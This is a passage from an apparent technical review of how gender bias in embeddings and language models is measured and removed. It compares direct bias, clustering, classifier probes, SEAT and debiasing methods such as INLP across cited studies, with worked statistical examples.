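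These networks were only partly untrained, because they sat on top of ELMo's trained word layer, as Voita and Titov's did. This setup shows what the layers that process context add, but it keeps any gender stereotype already present in the word layer. With random weights throughout, a new word's own vector carries almost no information about its gender, and what remains comes from spelling and the rest of the sentence. A random network still mixes neighbouring words together, so a "she" just before "nanny" will leave a trace. Some of the sentences behind Basta's classification scores may contain such cues, so the fully random version is a good check on those scores.

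### A 90% score with less evidence than an 80% one

In this invented example, two studies each train a classifier on 1,600 labelled sentences in which many words recur. Study A uses a large network and study B uses logistic regression.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after 100 sentences | 52% | 76% |
| After 200 | 55% | 78% |
| After 400 | 62% | 79% |
| After 800 | 75% | 80% |
| After 1,600 | 90% | 80% |
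| Accuracy on random labels | 88% | 56% |
| Accuracy on an untrained network | 87% | 58% |
| Compression | 1.12 | 1.33 |

If each classifier is exactly as confident as it is accurate, encoding a sentence's label takes 0.81 bits at 75% accuracy and 0.72 bits at 80%. The compression score for the 1,600 labels is then 1,431 bits in study A and 1,206 bits in study B.

Study A's classifier improves as it is trained on more of the words, and it does nearly as well when the labels are random or the model is untrained, so its 90% accuracy mostly reflects memorization. The rule that Study B's classifier learns from the first 100 sentences also holds for later ones, and the classifier fails when the labels are random or the model is untrained. Its 80% accuracy is therefore much better evidence that the model's vectors separate the two groups of words, though only a topic control could show that gender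 is the reason.

### When a low score means little

A low score can also mislead, because the labels may contain little for a classifier to find. Hai and Li analyse this using the share of texts that carry an explicit gender marker such as "man" or "mother" (α) and the class separation (s). The class separation is the distance between the average male and female vectors, measured in standard deviations along the direction that separates them best. If projections onto this direction average 3 for female texts and −1 for male ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, the separation is 2.

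Their model assumes that marked texts form two bell-shaped clouds, one per gender, and that unmarked texts form a third cloud midway between them, with labels that are pure chance. The best AUC that any classifier can reach is then

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Each term covers one kind of comparison between a female-labelled and a male-labelled text. Both texts are marked with probability α², and the classifier has the full separation to work with. Exactly one is marked with probability 2α(1 − α), which leaves half the separation. Otherwise neither is marked, and the classifier can only guess.

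With a separation of 8 and 30% of texts marked, Φ(5.66) is practically 1 and Φ(2.83) is 0.998, so the best AUC is 0.09 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.754. The same model reaches 1.0 when every text is marked. A curved boundary would not raise the 0.754, because the limit comes from the labels.

Hai and Li tested this on six open-weight models. The first condition used 680 marked sentences, and the second used 300 sentences, 30% of them marked. These are their results for gender.

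| Model | Separation | AUC, all marked | AUC, 30% marked | Predicted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.4 | 1.000 | 0.699 | 0.755 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 14.2 | 1.000 | 0.702 | 0.755 |
| GPT-2 Large | 16.4 | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.755 |
| GPT-2 XL | 18.7 | 1.000 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| BERT-base | 13.3 | 1.000 | 0.671 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.3 | 1.000 | 0.686 | 0.754 |

All six models get a perfect score on the fully marked sentences, so those sentences can't be used to rank them. Scores on the mixed samples fall 0.04 to 0.08 short of the maximum, which Hai and Li attribute to the classifier having few examples to learn from. They recommend ranking models by separation or by AUC on mixed samples. For gender, the two rankings agree only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.6 across the six models, and several of the differences in AUC are no larger than the variation between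 runs.

The markers are gendered by definition, so none of these figures measures stereotyping. Hai and Li's only evidence on stereotypes comes from the experiment with 16 professions.

### How large a sample a null result needs

If the scores have nothing to do with the labels, the AUC on n test texts, half of each gender, averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For a good chance of detecting a real signal, the best achievable AUC has to exceed 0.5 by z₁ + z₂ of these standard deviations. Setting z₁ to 1.64 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detection. From this Hai and Li derive the smallest detectable share of marked texts:

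α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

This approximation holds only for weak separation, up to about 2. Beyond a separation of about 6, further separation no longer helps and the threshold becomes

α* ≈ (z₁ + z₂) / √(3n)

All the models in the table are in this second range, but Hai and Li's abstract gives only the first formula. With 300 test texts and a separation of 8, the second formula gives a threshold of 8.3%, more than twice the 3.7% from the first. Separations between the two ranges require solving the full AUC formula numerically.

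Even the correct threshold is optimistic, because it assumes a perfect classifier. On synthetic data, trained classifiers needed roughly 2 to 2.5 times the predicted share. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used in turn as the test set, also makes chance results more variable. Hai and Li compensate by multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4. When they treated five re-splits of the same data as independent, the false-alarm rate rose from the intended 5% to between 22% and 37%. The same error could arise when averaging ten runs on one word list, as Basta does, if the runs are treated as independent.

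Under their rule for telling an unbiased model from too small a sample, the researcher counts the share of marked texts before the test, decides on the smallest separation worth detecting, and calculates how many test texts are needed to detect it. At high separation, about 230 texts are enough when 10% are marked, but more than 5,000 are needed when only 2% are. If the corpus is smaller than required, the researcher should conclude that the study was too small to show whether the model is biased. If the corpus is large enough and the AUC still isn't clearly above chance, the researcher can report that the model probably has no signal as strong as the chosen minimum.

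That last step also requires checking the training set, since the calculation covers only the test texts. One can run the same procedure, with equally few training examples, on words that are gendered by definition. If the classifier fails on those words too, its failure on stereotyped words is not evidence about the model.

By this calculation, the standard word list is large enough even in PubMed, but a list of professions alone may not be. With all 68 of PubMed's professions in the test set, the true AUC would have to be about 0.68 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting bias, so it could easily miss a moderate bias.

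### Testing the assumptions

The formula depends most on the assumption that unmarked texts carry no information about their labels. This is true in Hai and Li's main experiments because they labelled those texts at random, but it is unlikely to hold in a real corpus, where a text about a nurse is more often about a woman. When Hai and Li redrew the labels to match occupational stereotypes 75% of the time, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as marked texts became rare, instead of falling to 0.5. The formula treats this excess over 0.5 as zero, although it is what someone studying stereotypes wants to measure.

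The separations also depend on the templates. After a language model paraphrased the sentences, the separation for gender fell from 10.4 to 5.3 in GPT-2 Small and from 8.3 to 2.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. The AUC barely changed and was still 0.984 in Qwen. The same eight pairs of gendered words also recur throughout the training and test sets, so the classifiers may have learned those 16 words instead of gender in general. Testing the classifiers on pairs held out of training would settle this.

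The formula may still be useful for word lists if α stands for the share of words whose labels reflect a real association in the model. If half of the labels on the list of 5,000 were noise for the model under test, the best possible accuracy would be 75% and the best AUC 0.875, however strongly the model associated the other words with a gender. An accuracy of 75% could therefore come from a model with strong stereotypes about half of the words or weak ones about all of them.

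### Names and writing style in Llama

*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, August 2026) shows both kinds of error in a more recent model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Van Koevering and Field took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles, one with features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and one without them. They also told the model to sign off with one of 20 common male or female names. They then averaged the vectors of all the words in each prompt and trained logistic regression on every layer.

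The classifier recovered the gender of the name with at most 71.7% accuracy. Its accuracy for writing style was above 96% from the first layer onward and peaked at 98.8%. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the model encodes the name's gender much more weakly than writing style. This fits the model's behaviour, since the names had virtually no effect on its replies, while the style associated with women made them plainer and less formal.

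The two accuracies are hard to compare. A name is one or two words in a prompt that may have dozens, so averaging the word vectors dilutes its effect. A classifier that used only the name's vector might do far better. The style features are spread over the whole prompt, and GPT-4 inserted them on instruction, so simply counting words like "maybe" would separate many of the prompts. The 98.8% accuracy may therefore show that the vectors encode hedging without showing that they associate it with women.

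It is also puzzling that the classifier was at chance for style in the input layer, before the model processes any context. An average of input vectors should reflect how often "maybe" and "we" occur, so logistic regression ought to have done much better. Running the same classifier on plain word counts would show whether something went wrong in that layer, and how much of the 98.8% depends on the model.

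## Results when several tests are run on the same model

Basta and colleagues ran all four tests on ELMo in two studies, so their work is the most direct evidence on whether the tests agree. They recommended classification and the neighbour test in the first study, but in the second, published a year later, they called the gender direction and direct bias the most reliable.

### The 2019 study of ELMo

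Basta and colleagues presented the first study at a 2019 workshop on gender bias in language processing. They tested ELMo on English news and compared its scores with published scores for word2vec before and after debiasing. The table gives the word2vec scores as the original papers reported them.

| Test | word2vec | Debiased word2vec | ELMo, average | ELMo, range over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
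| Direct bias | 0.08 | about 0 | 0.03 | not reported |
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 70.1% | 69.1–71.3% |
| Classification accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 85.56% | 83.33–88.43% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.89 | 0.801–0.961 |

The zero is there by design, because the debiasing method removes each neutral word's projection onto the gender direction.

All four scores suggest some bias in ELMo, although its direct bias of 0.03 may be hardly more than a random direction would produce. The tests rank ELMo differently among the three embeddings. Clustering and classification rank it as the least biased, direct bias puts it in the middle, and the neighbour test ranks it as the most biased.

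Basta and colleagues state in their abstract that contextual embeddings are less biased than standard ones, even when the standard ones have been debiased. Only the clustering and classification results support the comparison with debiased embeddings, and ELMo's best classification run came within half a point of the debiased score. In their conclusion, they say more cautiously that the study can't settle whether contextual embeddings increase or reduce bias. They report that ELMo reduces bias as measured by the gender direction, direct bias and clustering, but preserves or even amplifies it as measured by classification and neighbours.

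That division depends partly on a misprint. The paper swaps two classification figures from Gonen and Goldberg, giving 88.88% for ordinary word2vec and 98.25% for the debiased version. It also prints word2vec's neighbour correlation as 0.774 instead of 0.747, but this doesn't change the ranking, since ELMo's 0.89 is higher than either figure.

The swap changes the gap between ELMo and each version of word2vec, but not the ranking, because ELMo's accuracy is below both word2vec figures. The paper describes ELMo as only slightly less accurate than both versions, which is true only of the debiased one. ELMo is 12.7 points less accurate than ordinary word2vec, and its error rate is about eight times as high. With the correct figures, classification is another test on which ELMo looks clearly less biased than word2vec. Only the neighbour test still gives the opposite result, and it drew its neighbours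 from the short profession list instead of a large vocabulary, which can raise the correlation for any model.

### Does a higher score make a better test?

The tests' scores have different units and baselines, so an accuracy of 85.56% does not indicate more bias than an average cosine of 0.03. Basta and colleagues advise anyone evaluating a debiasing method for contextual embeddings to emphasise classification and neighbours because these two "show higher bias" than the rest, but the scores don't support that comparison. Even clustering and classification, which both report accuracy, can't be compared this way. The clustering list contains the more extreme words, which ought to be easier to sort, yet ELMo scored 15 points lower on it. The gap must come largely from the methods, since a classifier learns from labels and k-means does not.

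A test can also score high on everything. In the later study, the test counted nearly every profession as a neighbour of every other, so the neighbour correlation for PubMed was exactly 1. Under the 2019 reasoning, that result would make it the best test.

The same model can even get very different scores from the same test, depending on the sentences used. In Hai and Li's experiments, for example, the AUC fell from 1.0 to about 0.7 when only 30% of the sentences stated a gender. The highest score therefore doesn't identify the best test, because sentences that state a gender raise the score but reveal least about stereotypes.

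A better argument for the 2019 advice is that a debiasing method can only show an improvement on a test if the model starts with a score above what that test gives when there is no gender bias to find. ELMo's direct bias was already close to that baseline, whereas its classification accuracy could have fallen by 35 points, at least before any control for topic. Nobody had measured this gap for the neighbour test.

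A similar problem affects the second study's choice of tests. Basta gives three reasons for leaving out association tests such as WEAT. Two are published criticisms of the method, and the third is that an earlier study applied such a test to ELMo and BERT and found no evidence of bias. If researchers drop tests because they found no bias, the remaining tests will agree that bias is present, but their agreement will mean very little.

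### The larger study and its new advice

Basta and colleagues published the larger study in a journal in July 2020, and Basta's thesis gives the full results. These are the scores for ELMo's top layer on the four English corpora. They exclude the neighbour test because its neighbourhoods are crowded.

| Corpus | Direct bias | Clustering accuracy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 0.031 | 67.9% | 87.1% |
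| News | 0.028 | 66.4% | 83% |
| PubMed | 0.021 | 79.4% | 85.2% |
| Europarl | 0.050 | 68.4% | 86% |

The advice is now nearly the opposite. Basta calls the gender direction and direct bias the most reliable measures because they capture gender directly, and recommends dropping the neighbour test when a corpus contains few professions. Basta describes clustering and classification as "synchronized" and more discriminating than direct bias, but more dependent on which words a corpus contains.

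Reliability normally means that repeating a measurement gives a similar result. Basta repeated the other three tests with new sentences, but not direct bias, so the study contains no evidence on whether direct bias is reliable in this sense. Basta argues instead that direct bias is convenient, because it needs only definitional pairs and a list of professions, which are easier to carry over to a new corpus or language than a list of 5,000 biased words. This is an advantage, but it does not show that the test's results are correct.

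Europarl has the highest direct bias of the four corpora, but its first principal component also stood out least clearly, which is a reason for caution. Its first two components both explained more variance than the rest, so a score based on the first alone may leave out part of what the swapped sentences have in common.

Direct bias is not clearly less discriminating than clustering or classification. Its highest value is 2.4 times its lowest, while clustering accuracy varies by only two points, excluding PubMed, and classification accuracy by about four. Basta may mean that clustering and classification scores are further above their baselines, but that would repeat the 2019 argument.

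### Ranking the four corpora

If clustering and classification really move together, they should put the corpora in a similar order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. It is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. From lowest to highest, the clustering ranks for TED talks, news, PubMed and Europarl are 2, 1, 4 and 3. The classification ranks are 4, 1, 2 and 3. The differences are −2, 0, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 8, and ρ is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

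The same calculation for the other pairs, and for the scores from all three layers joined end to end, gives the following.

| Pair of tests | Top layer | Three layers joined |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bias and clustering | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Direct bias and classification | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Clustering and classification | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The two tests that Basta calls synchronized produce rankings that are almost unrelated in the top layer and somewhat opposed in the joined layers. "Synchronized" is correct if it means only that both tests score above chance in all four corpora, which is the weakest kind of agreement. The rankings from direct bias and classification match best.

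However, these correlations can't show that the tests disagree. Four items have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated tests would produce a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in five, and a perfect match or a perfect reversal one time in twelve. Leaving out PubMed, whose clustering runs differed by 22 points, changes the correlation between direct bias and clustering from −0.2 to 1.

The corpora also differ in which listed words they contain, which is partly why Basta chose not to compare them. The order is also fragile. Both studies ran the clustering test on ELMo with English news, but the score was 70.1% in the 2019 study and 66.4% in the later one. (The 2019 paper doesn't say which layers it used, but joining the layers in the later study gives only 66.9%.) Using the 2019 score in the table would move news from last place to second.

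A more basic problem is that Basta does not describe training a separate ELMo on each corpus. The model was apparently the same throughout, and only the sentences and the surviving words changed. The four conditions may therefore differ little in bias, in which case their ranking is mostly noise. Ranking different models would be more informative. A correlation would have to reach about 0.65 with ten models, or about 0.45 with twenty, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

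Gonen and Goldberg ran three tests on both word2vec and an ordinary GloVe embedding. GloVe scored higher on clustering (100% against 99.9%), classification (98.65% against 98.25%) and the neighbour test for professions (0.820 against 0.747). The tests agree on the order, but the clustering gap is one word in a thousand and the classification gap is 16 words in 4,000. The labels also came from each embedding itself, so the clustering and classification tests did not use the same words for both.

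### One dataset, three different answers

Two tests can disagree even when both work as intended. Suppose each word has a vector of two numbers. The first number reflects gender. It is centred at +1 for female-stereotyped words and −1 for male-stereotyped words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. The second number reflects topic and has the same distribution for both groups, centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 5.

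A trained classifier uses only the first number and splits the words at zero. Each group's centre is two standard deviations from that boundary, so the classifier labels 97.7% of the words correctly.

K-means divides the words into two groups so that the average squared distance between a word and its group's centre is as small as possible. That average is about 25.2 when the words are split by gender and about 10.3 when they are split by topic, so k-means splits them by topic. Because topic is unrelated to gender, its accuracy stays near 50%. K-means would split the words by gender only if the standard deviation of the topic axis fell below about 1.3.

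In the direct-bias test, the cosines with the gender direction are modest even if the researcher finds that direction exactly, because most of each vector's length comes from topic. They shrink further as one adds more axes that both groups share, like the topic axis. The last column shows what a random direction would score on the same words.

| Shared axes | Classifier | K-means | Direct bias | Direct bias, random direction |
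|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | about 50% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 97.7% | about 50% | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 97.7% | about 50% | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The classifier's accuracy assumes it has enough training words to learn which axes to ignore. In the last row, direct bias is a quarter of the value expected for a random direction, yet a classifier can recover the gender label of almost every word. A direct bias at or below the chance level therefore shows that gender accounts for a small part of what distinguishes one word from another, not that the model's vectors lack gender information. PubMed may be a real example. Its direct bias is 0.021, compared with about 0.025 expected for a random direction, but its classification accuracy is 85.2%.

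The test results also depend on the units. Dividing the topic numbers by 5 in the version with a single shared axis leaves every word's gender value unchanged, but k-means accuracy rises from about 50% to 97.7% and direct bias roughly doubles to 0.74. Only the classifier's score stays the same. This rescaling works because gender has its own axis. In a real embedding, gender is spread over many numbers, so rescaling each one separately would not have such a clean effect.

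ELMo's scores look like a milder version of this example, with low direct bias, middling clustering and high classification. If its vectors have a similar structure, the three tests do not conflict. The classifier measures whether the two groups of words can be separated at all, k-means measures whether that separation is the largest one in the list, and direct bias measures how much of a typical vector lies along one particular line. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, because a classifier that had learned only the words' topics could produce the same pattern.

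### Association tests on five BERT-style models

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, which appeared in its final form in 2022, compares a wider set of measures. It starts from the rule that two accurate measures should agree on which of two sets of professions shows more bias. The 2021 preprint adds that if the measures rank the sets differently, at least one measure must be inaccurate.

Different rankings show that one measure is wrong only if both are meant to capture the same property. In the invented dataset, the classifier and k-means would rank two embeddings differently whenever the one with more gender information also had more variation in topic, and neither ranking would be wrong. The disagreement is still a problem for anyone who wants to call one model "less biased" without saying in which respect.

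The first experiments used one model, BERT-base, and drew 20 random sets of ten professions from each side of a stereotyped list. They applied the same association test, SEAT, to each set and changed only how they obtained a word's vector. Using the first word piece or the average of all pieces made little difference, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.90. Replacing the word's own vector with one for the whole sentence lowered the correlation to between 0.45 and 0.59. So when two studies use different tests and their results correlate at about 0.5, the choice of vector might explain the whole discrepancy.

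A later experiment compared complete measures across five models: two sizes of BERT, a multilingual BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. SEAT and two variants of it, all based on the WEAT formula, had correlations of 0.76 to 0.89 with one another, but −0.14 to −0.49 with a measure based on word probabilities. That measure hides the pronoun in a sentence such as "He is a nurse" and calculates how much the profession changes the probability of "he" or "she" in the gap.

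Tests on vectors may form one family and tests on predictions another, but five models are too few to show it. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 in absolute value to be distinguishable from zero, and the 95% confidence interval around −0.49 runs from roughly −0.96 to 0.69. Some agreement among the three association tests is also to be expected, because they share a formula and differ mainly in their sentences and in how they extract the vector.

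The comparison leaves out methods that rely on a gender direction, including those of Basta and colleagues, because they are "less suited to obtain numerical bias scores". According to the preprint, researchers often identify the direction by looking at a plot. This is a fair objection to judging a plot of principal components by eye, but direct bias produces a number once someone has fixed a direction. The experiments also leave out clustering and classification. They show that measures of bias can diverge on one model, but not whether the four tests that Basta and colleagues used diverge.

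### Attention and hidden states in Qwen

Recent studies have begun to run two internal measures on the same large language model. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) examined three Alibaba models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ, which is trained to reason before it answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a stereotypical option, an anti-stereotypical one and one meaning "cannot be determined", which was always correct.

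The first measure concerns attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. For each head, Pearman and colleagues compared the attention going to the stereotypical word with the attention going to the anti-stereotypical one, with a positive score meaning that the stereotypical word got more. Certain groups of heads gave more attention to whichever word matched the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, these heads were concentrated around layer 8 and in layers 14 to 17.

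For the second measure, Pearman and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict from the vectors in a given layer which of the three kinds of answer the model would choose. In each model, they did this for two layers with high attention scores, one with a low score and one picked at random. The predictions were accurate for nearly all of these layers, and the exceptions were all among the earliest layers. Accuracy was high whether or not a layer's heads favoured one of the words, so they conclude that the two measures are unrelated.

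The evidence that attention scores and classifier accuracy are not closely connected is thin. No correlation coefficient is reported, and one based on four layers per model would be very uncertain. Accuracy is also close to its maximum almost everywhere, which leaves hardly any variation for attention scores to explain. The way these models work would produce this result even if the two measures were closely connected, because each layer adds its output to a running vector that passes to the next layer. If heads in layer 15 write information about a stereotype into that vector, a classifier can still find it in layer 25, where no head attends strongly to either word.

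When Pearman and colleagues asked the models to think step by step before answering, attention became more balanced between the two words overall. Classifier accuracy generally fell in Qwen2.5-7B and QwQ, but it rose in Qwen2.5-32B. The two measures therefore gave opposite results on whether reasoning had made Qwen2.5-32B less biased. But these classifiers predict the model's answer, not the gender associated with a word, so accuracy could have risen just because the reasoning text had already revealed the answer.

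The classifiers for Qwen2.5-32B were nearly perfectly accurate on two sets of questions, but Pearman and colleagues discarded them because the model almost always gave the same answer. On one set, it chose "cannot be determined" 99.89% of the time.

### Models with a known order

*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, September 2026) compared two internal measures on the same versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma. Both measures use sentences about social groups, favourable sentences ("This person is trustworthy") and unfavourable sentences ("This person is unreliable"). One follows SEAT and compares a group's average cosine similarity to the favourable sentences with its average similarity to the unfavourable ones.

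The second measure first replaces each sentence's vector with a list of its cosines to 1,000 fixed sentences, called anchors:

r(x) = [cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a₁₀₀₀))]

Here e(x) is the model's vector for sentence x, and a₁ to a₁₀₀₀ are the anchors. The method then measures whether the group's list is closer to the lists for favourable or unfavourable sentences, and how this changes after further training. It uses anchors because training can stretch a model's vector space, which changes cosines even if the model's associations stay the same. A position relative to many anchors should be less sensitive to this stretching.

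The two measures use the same sentences and vectors, but on two of three benchmarks of biased output, the anchor-based measure was better in all three model families at identifying the versions whose output had become more biased. The experiment tests whether models represent many social groups favourably, which is different from testing for gender associations such as linking nurses with women. Still, it shows that two otherwise identical tests can disagree because they measure distance differently.

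The design used by Jeliński and colleagues would also suit a comparison of gender tests. They trained one copy of each model on harmful text and another on harmless text, then blended the two copies in five proportions. Each resulting series of seven models had an intended order from least to most harmful, which Basta's four corpora could not provide. One could do the same with text that follows gender stereotypes and text that reverses them, then run direct bias, clustering and classification on every blend. A test that failed to recover the order would be a poor choice for comparing models, whatever its average score.

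## How the tests respond when gender information is removed

Removing gender from a model's vectors also helps check whether the tests measure the same thing. If direct bias, clustering, the neighbour test and classification all depended on the same structure, removing that structure would bring every score down to its baseline. This comparison is cleaner than ranking corpora because the words and labels stay fixed and only the vectors change.

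### Deleting the gender direction

Gonen and Goldberg compared two debiased static embeddings with their originals. Hard-Debiased is the debiased word2vec that Basta and colleagues compared with ELMo. Its gender-neutral words have no projection onto the gender direction. GN-GloVe is a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender information in the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number. Each word's gender label comes from its projection onto the gender direction before debiasing.

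| Test | word2vec | Hard-Debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classification accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Hard-Debiased embeddings have zero direct bias, but their scores on the clustering and classification tests are still close to those of the original embeddings. A researcher who measured only direct bias would think the debiasing had worked completely.

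The other tests also disagree about which method removed more gender information. Clustering accuracy fell by 7 points in Hard-Debiased and 14 in GN-GloVe, while classification accuracy fell by 9 points in Hard-Debiased and 2 in GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe looks more effective on clustering but less effective on classification and neighbours. The comparison is rough because the two embeddings have different vocabularies, and it gives no basis for calling either method better overall.

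The scores stay high because deleting one direction hardly changes the distances between words. The squared distance between two vectors is the squared gap along the gender direction plus the squared gap in everything else. Suppose "nurse", "receptionist" and "plumber" have length 1 and projections of 0.25, 0.20 and −0.20 onto the gender direction. Deleting that direction reduces the squared distance between "nurse" and "receptionist" by only 0.0025. If the cosine between "nurse" and "plumber" is 0.2, their squared distance falls from 1.6 to about 1.4, which still leaves "nurse" much closer to "receptionist".

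Deleting the she–he direction can also leave whole groups of words separated. The simplest way to separate male-labelled from female-labelled words is along the line between the two groups' averages, which may not be parallel to the she–he direction. If the two are 60 degrees apart, deleting the she–he direction leaves 87% of the distance between the averages.

### How much of the remainder is gender

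Words with the same gender stereotype also share topics, so some of the bias measured after debiasing may have nothing to do with gender. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "chemist", which may still count as male by its neighbours just because it lies near other scientific words that used to lean male.

This objection is serious for the standard word list, which has sports words on one side and clothing words on the other. Even removing gender perfectly would leave those topics in place, and the old labels would still match them. The 92.5% is therefore an upper limit on what hidden gender could explain. Deleting the direction from the "river" and "office" control before clustering would help here too.

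Some of Gonen and Goldberg's evidence avoids the problem, because they ran WEAT with first names such as Amy and John, which have no obvious topic, and without the word2vec labels. In Hard-Debiased, the association of female names with family and male names with careers was still highly significant, as was that of female names with arts and male names with mathematics (p = 0.00016). The association for arts and science was borderline (p = 0.047). In GN-GloVe, all three had p-values below 0.01. Some association with gender therefore survived, but these p-values don't measure how much weaker it had become.

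The objection also matters less for some purposes. Gonen and Goldberg worry about a CV filter that learns from past decisions to favour words typical of men's CVs. Such a filter could discriminate through shared topics alone, so high scores are a reason for concern whatever their cause. The topic control is needed first when the aim is to find out what the model associates with women.

### BERT and ALBERT after three kinds of debiasing

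Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, extended the comparison to contextual embeddings from BERT-large and ALBERT-large, a related model. They tested three debiasing methods:

- Counterfactual augmentation trains the model on text with the gendered words swapped.
- Context-debias retrains the model so that vectors for stereotyped words are at right angles to those for gendered words.
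- Sent-debias leaves the model alone and subtracts the gender component from the vectors it produces.

They scored each version with the word-level variant of SEAT and with a probability score based on which pronoun the model predicts near a word like "doctor". They also designed a linear probe. Like one of Hai and Li's probes, it trains on words gendered by definition and then predicts the gender of stereotyped words. They checked it on gendered words outside the training set, and took the stereotyped words from sentences without gendered words. They measured the probe's confidence as the average distance of its predicted probability from 0.5.

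| Model | SEAT effect size | Probability score | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.675 | 1.301 | 78% | 0.20 |
| BERT, counterfactual augmentation | 1.148 | 0.409 | 75% | 0.16 |
| BERT, Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 62% | 0.16 |
| BERT, Sent-debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 76% | 0.02 |
| ALBERT | 1.715 | 0.870 | 83% | 0.33 |
| ALBERT, counterfactual augmentation | 1.170 | 0.654 | 63% | 0.12 |
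| ALBERT, Context-debias | 0.244 | 1.343 | 63% | 0.19 |
| ALBERT, Sent-debias | 1.717 | 0.187 | 82% | 0.02 |

Context-debias cut the SEAT effect size by about 85% in both models, but the probability score got worse. The drop in SEAT is unsurprising because SEAT compares cosines between stereotyped and gendered words, and Context-debias trains those cosines towards zero.

Sent-debias had the reverse effect, lowering the probability score without improving SEAT. Tokpo and colleagues describe the SEAT result as worse, but their figures show no change in BERT and a change of 0.002 in ALBERT. Subtracting a gender component should change cosines with gendered words at least a little, so the SEAT run may have used vectors from before the subtraction. Context-debias is therefore the better evidence that the two scores conflict.

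Even two versions of the probability score can disagree. When Tokpo and colleagues predicted the stereotyped word from the gendered one, instead of the reverse, Context-debias improved ALBERT's score from 0.446 to 0.346 and counterfactual augmentation worsened it to 0.772. The table shows the opposite result for both methods.

After Sent-debias, the probe's confidence dropped to almost nothing, but its accuracy fell by only one or two points. A score can therefore fall while the gender information remains. If debiasing shrinks the gender component of every vector to a tenth of its size, the probabilities move close to 0.5, but most words stay on the same side of that threshold. A later classifier can undo the shrinkage with larger weights.

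The accuracies need a better baseline than the 50% that Tokpo and colleagues treat as ideal. Their stereotyped list has 21 female words and 30 distinct male ones, so if every word occurred equally often, labelling them all male would score 59%. The 62% and 63% after Context-debias may be barely above chance, whereas the 76% and 82% after Sent-debias are clearly above it. The published p-values, all below 10⁻⁴⁷, don't show how far the accuracies are above chance, because they come from a t-test on 100 random relabellings of the words, and such a p-value shrinks as one adds relabellings. The number of relabellings that matched the real accuracy would be more useful.

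### Removing what a classifier uses

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from Ravfogel and colleagues, learns gender directions from classifiers instead of using one chosen in advance. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats this with a new classifier on what is left until no linear classifier can predict gender. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, using 7,500 words of each gender and 7,500 neutral ones.

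| Test | Before | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, accuracy | 100% | 49.3% |
| K-means, V-measure | 100% | 0.31% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.852 | 0.734 |
| Small neural network, accuracy | not reported | 85.0% |

V-measure scores how well clusters match labels, from 0 to 100%. The clusters still matched the labels after the gender direction was deleted, but the match fell sharply after INLP. This is because k-means with two centres assigns each word to the nearer one, so a flat boundary separates the two groups, as in a linear classifier. If no flat boundary predicts the labels, k-means can't match them either. The three WEAT associations were also no longer significant after INLP, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.86.

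The neighbour correlation fell much less, and a small neural network with a curved boundary still got 85% right. Surprisingly, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, the classifier Basta used, scored at chance on the same vectors. A chance score from that classifier is therefore weak evidence that the gender information is gone.

Removing learned directions lowers a classifier's accuracy much more than removing chosen ones. Deleting the differences between ten standard pairs, such as she–he, left a linear classifier at 80.7% accuracy, whereas ten rounds of INLP left it at 54.4%. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) reduced accuracy to about 50% in GloVe by deleting a single direction trained to make linear classifiers fail. In the same study, deleting up to ten principal components of the standard pairs had no significant effect. That is hard to reconcile with the 80.7% result,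 because ten components should span the same space as ten pairs. The discrepancy may be because the software subtracted the average difference before computing the components, which would have left most of the gender direction in place.

### Erasure with a guarantee

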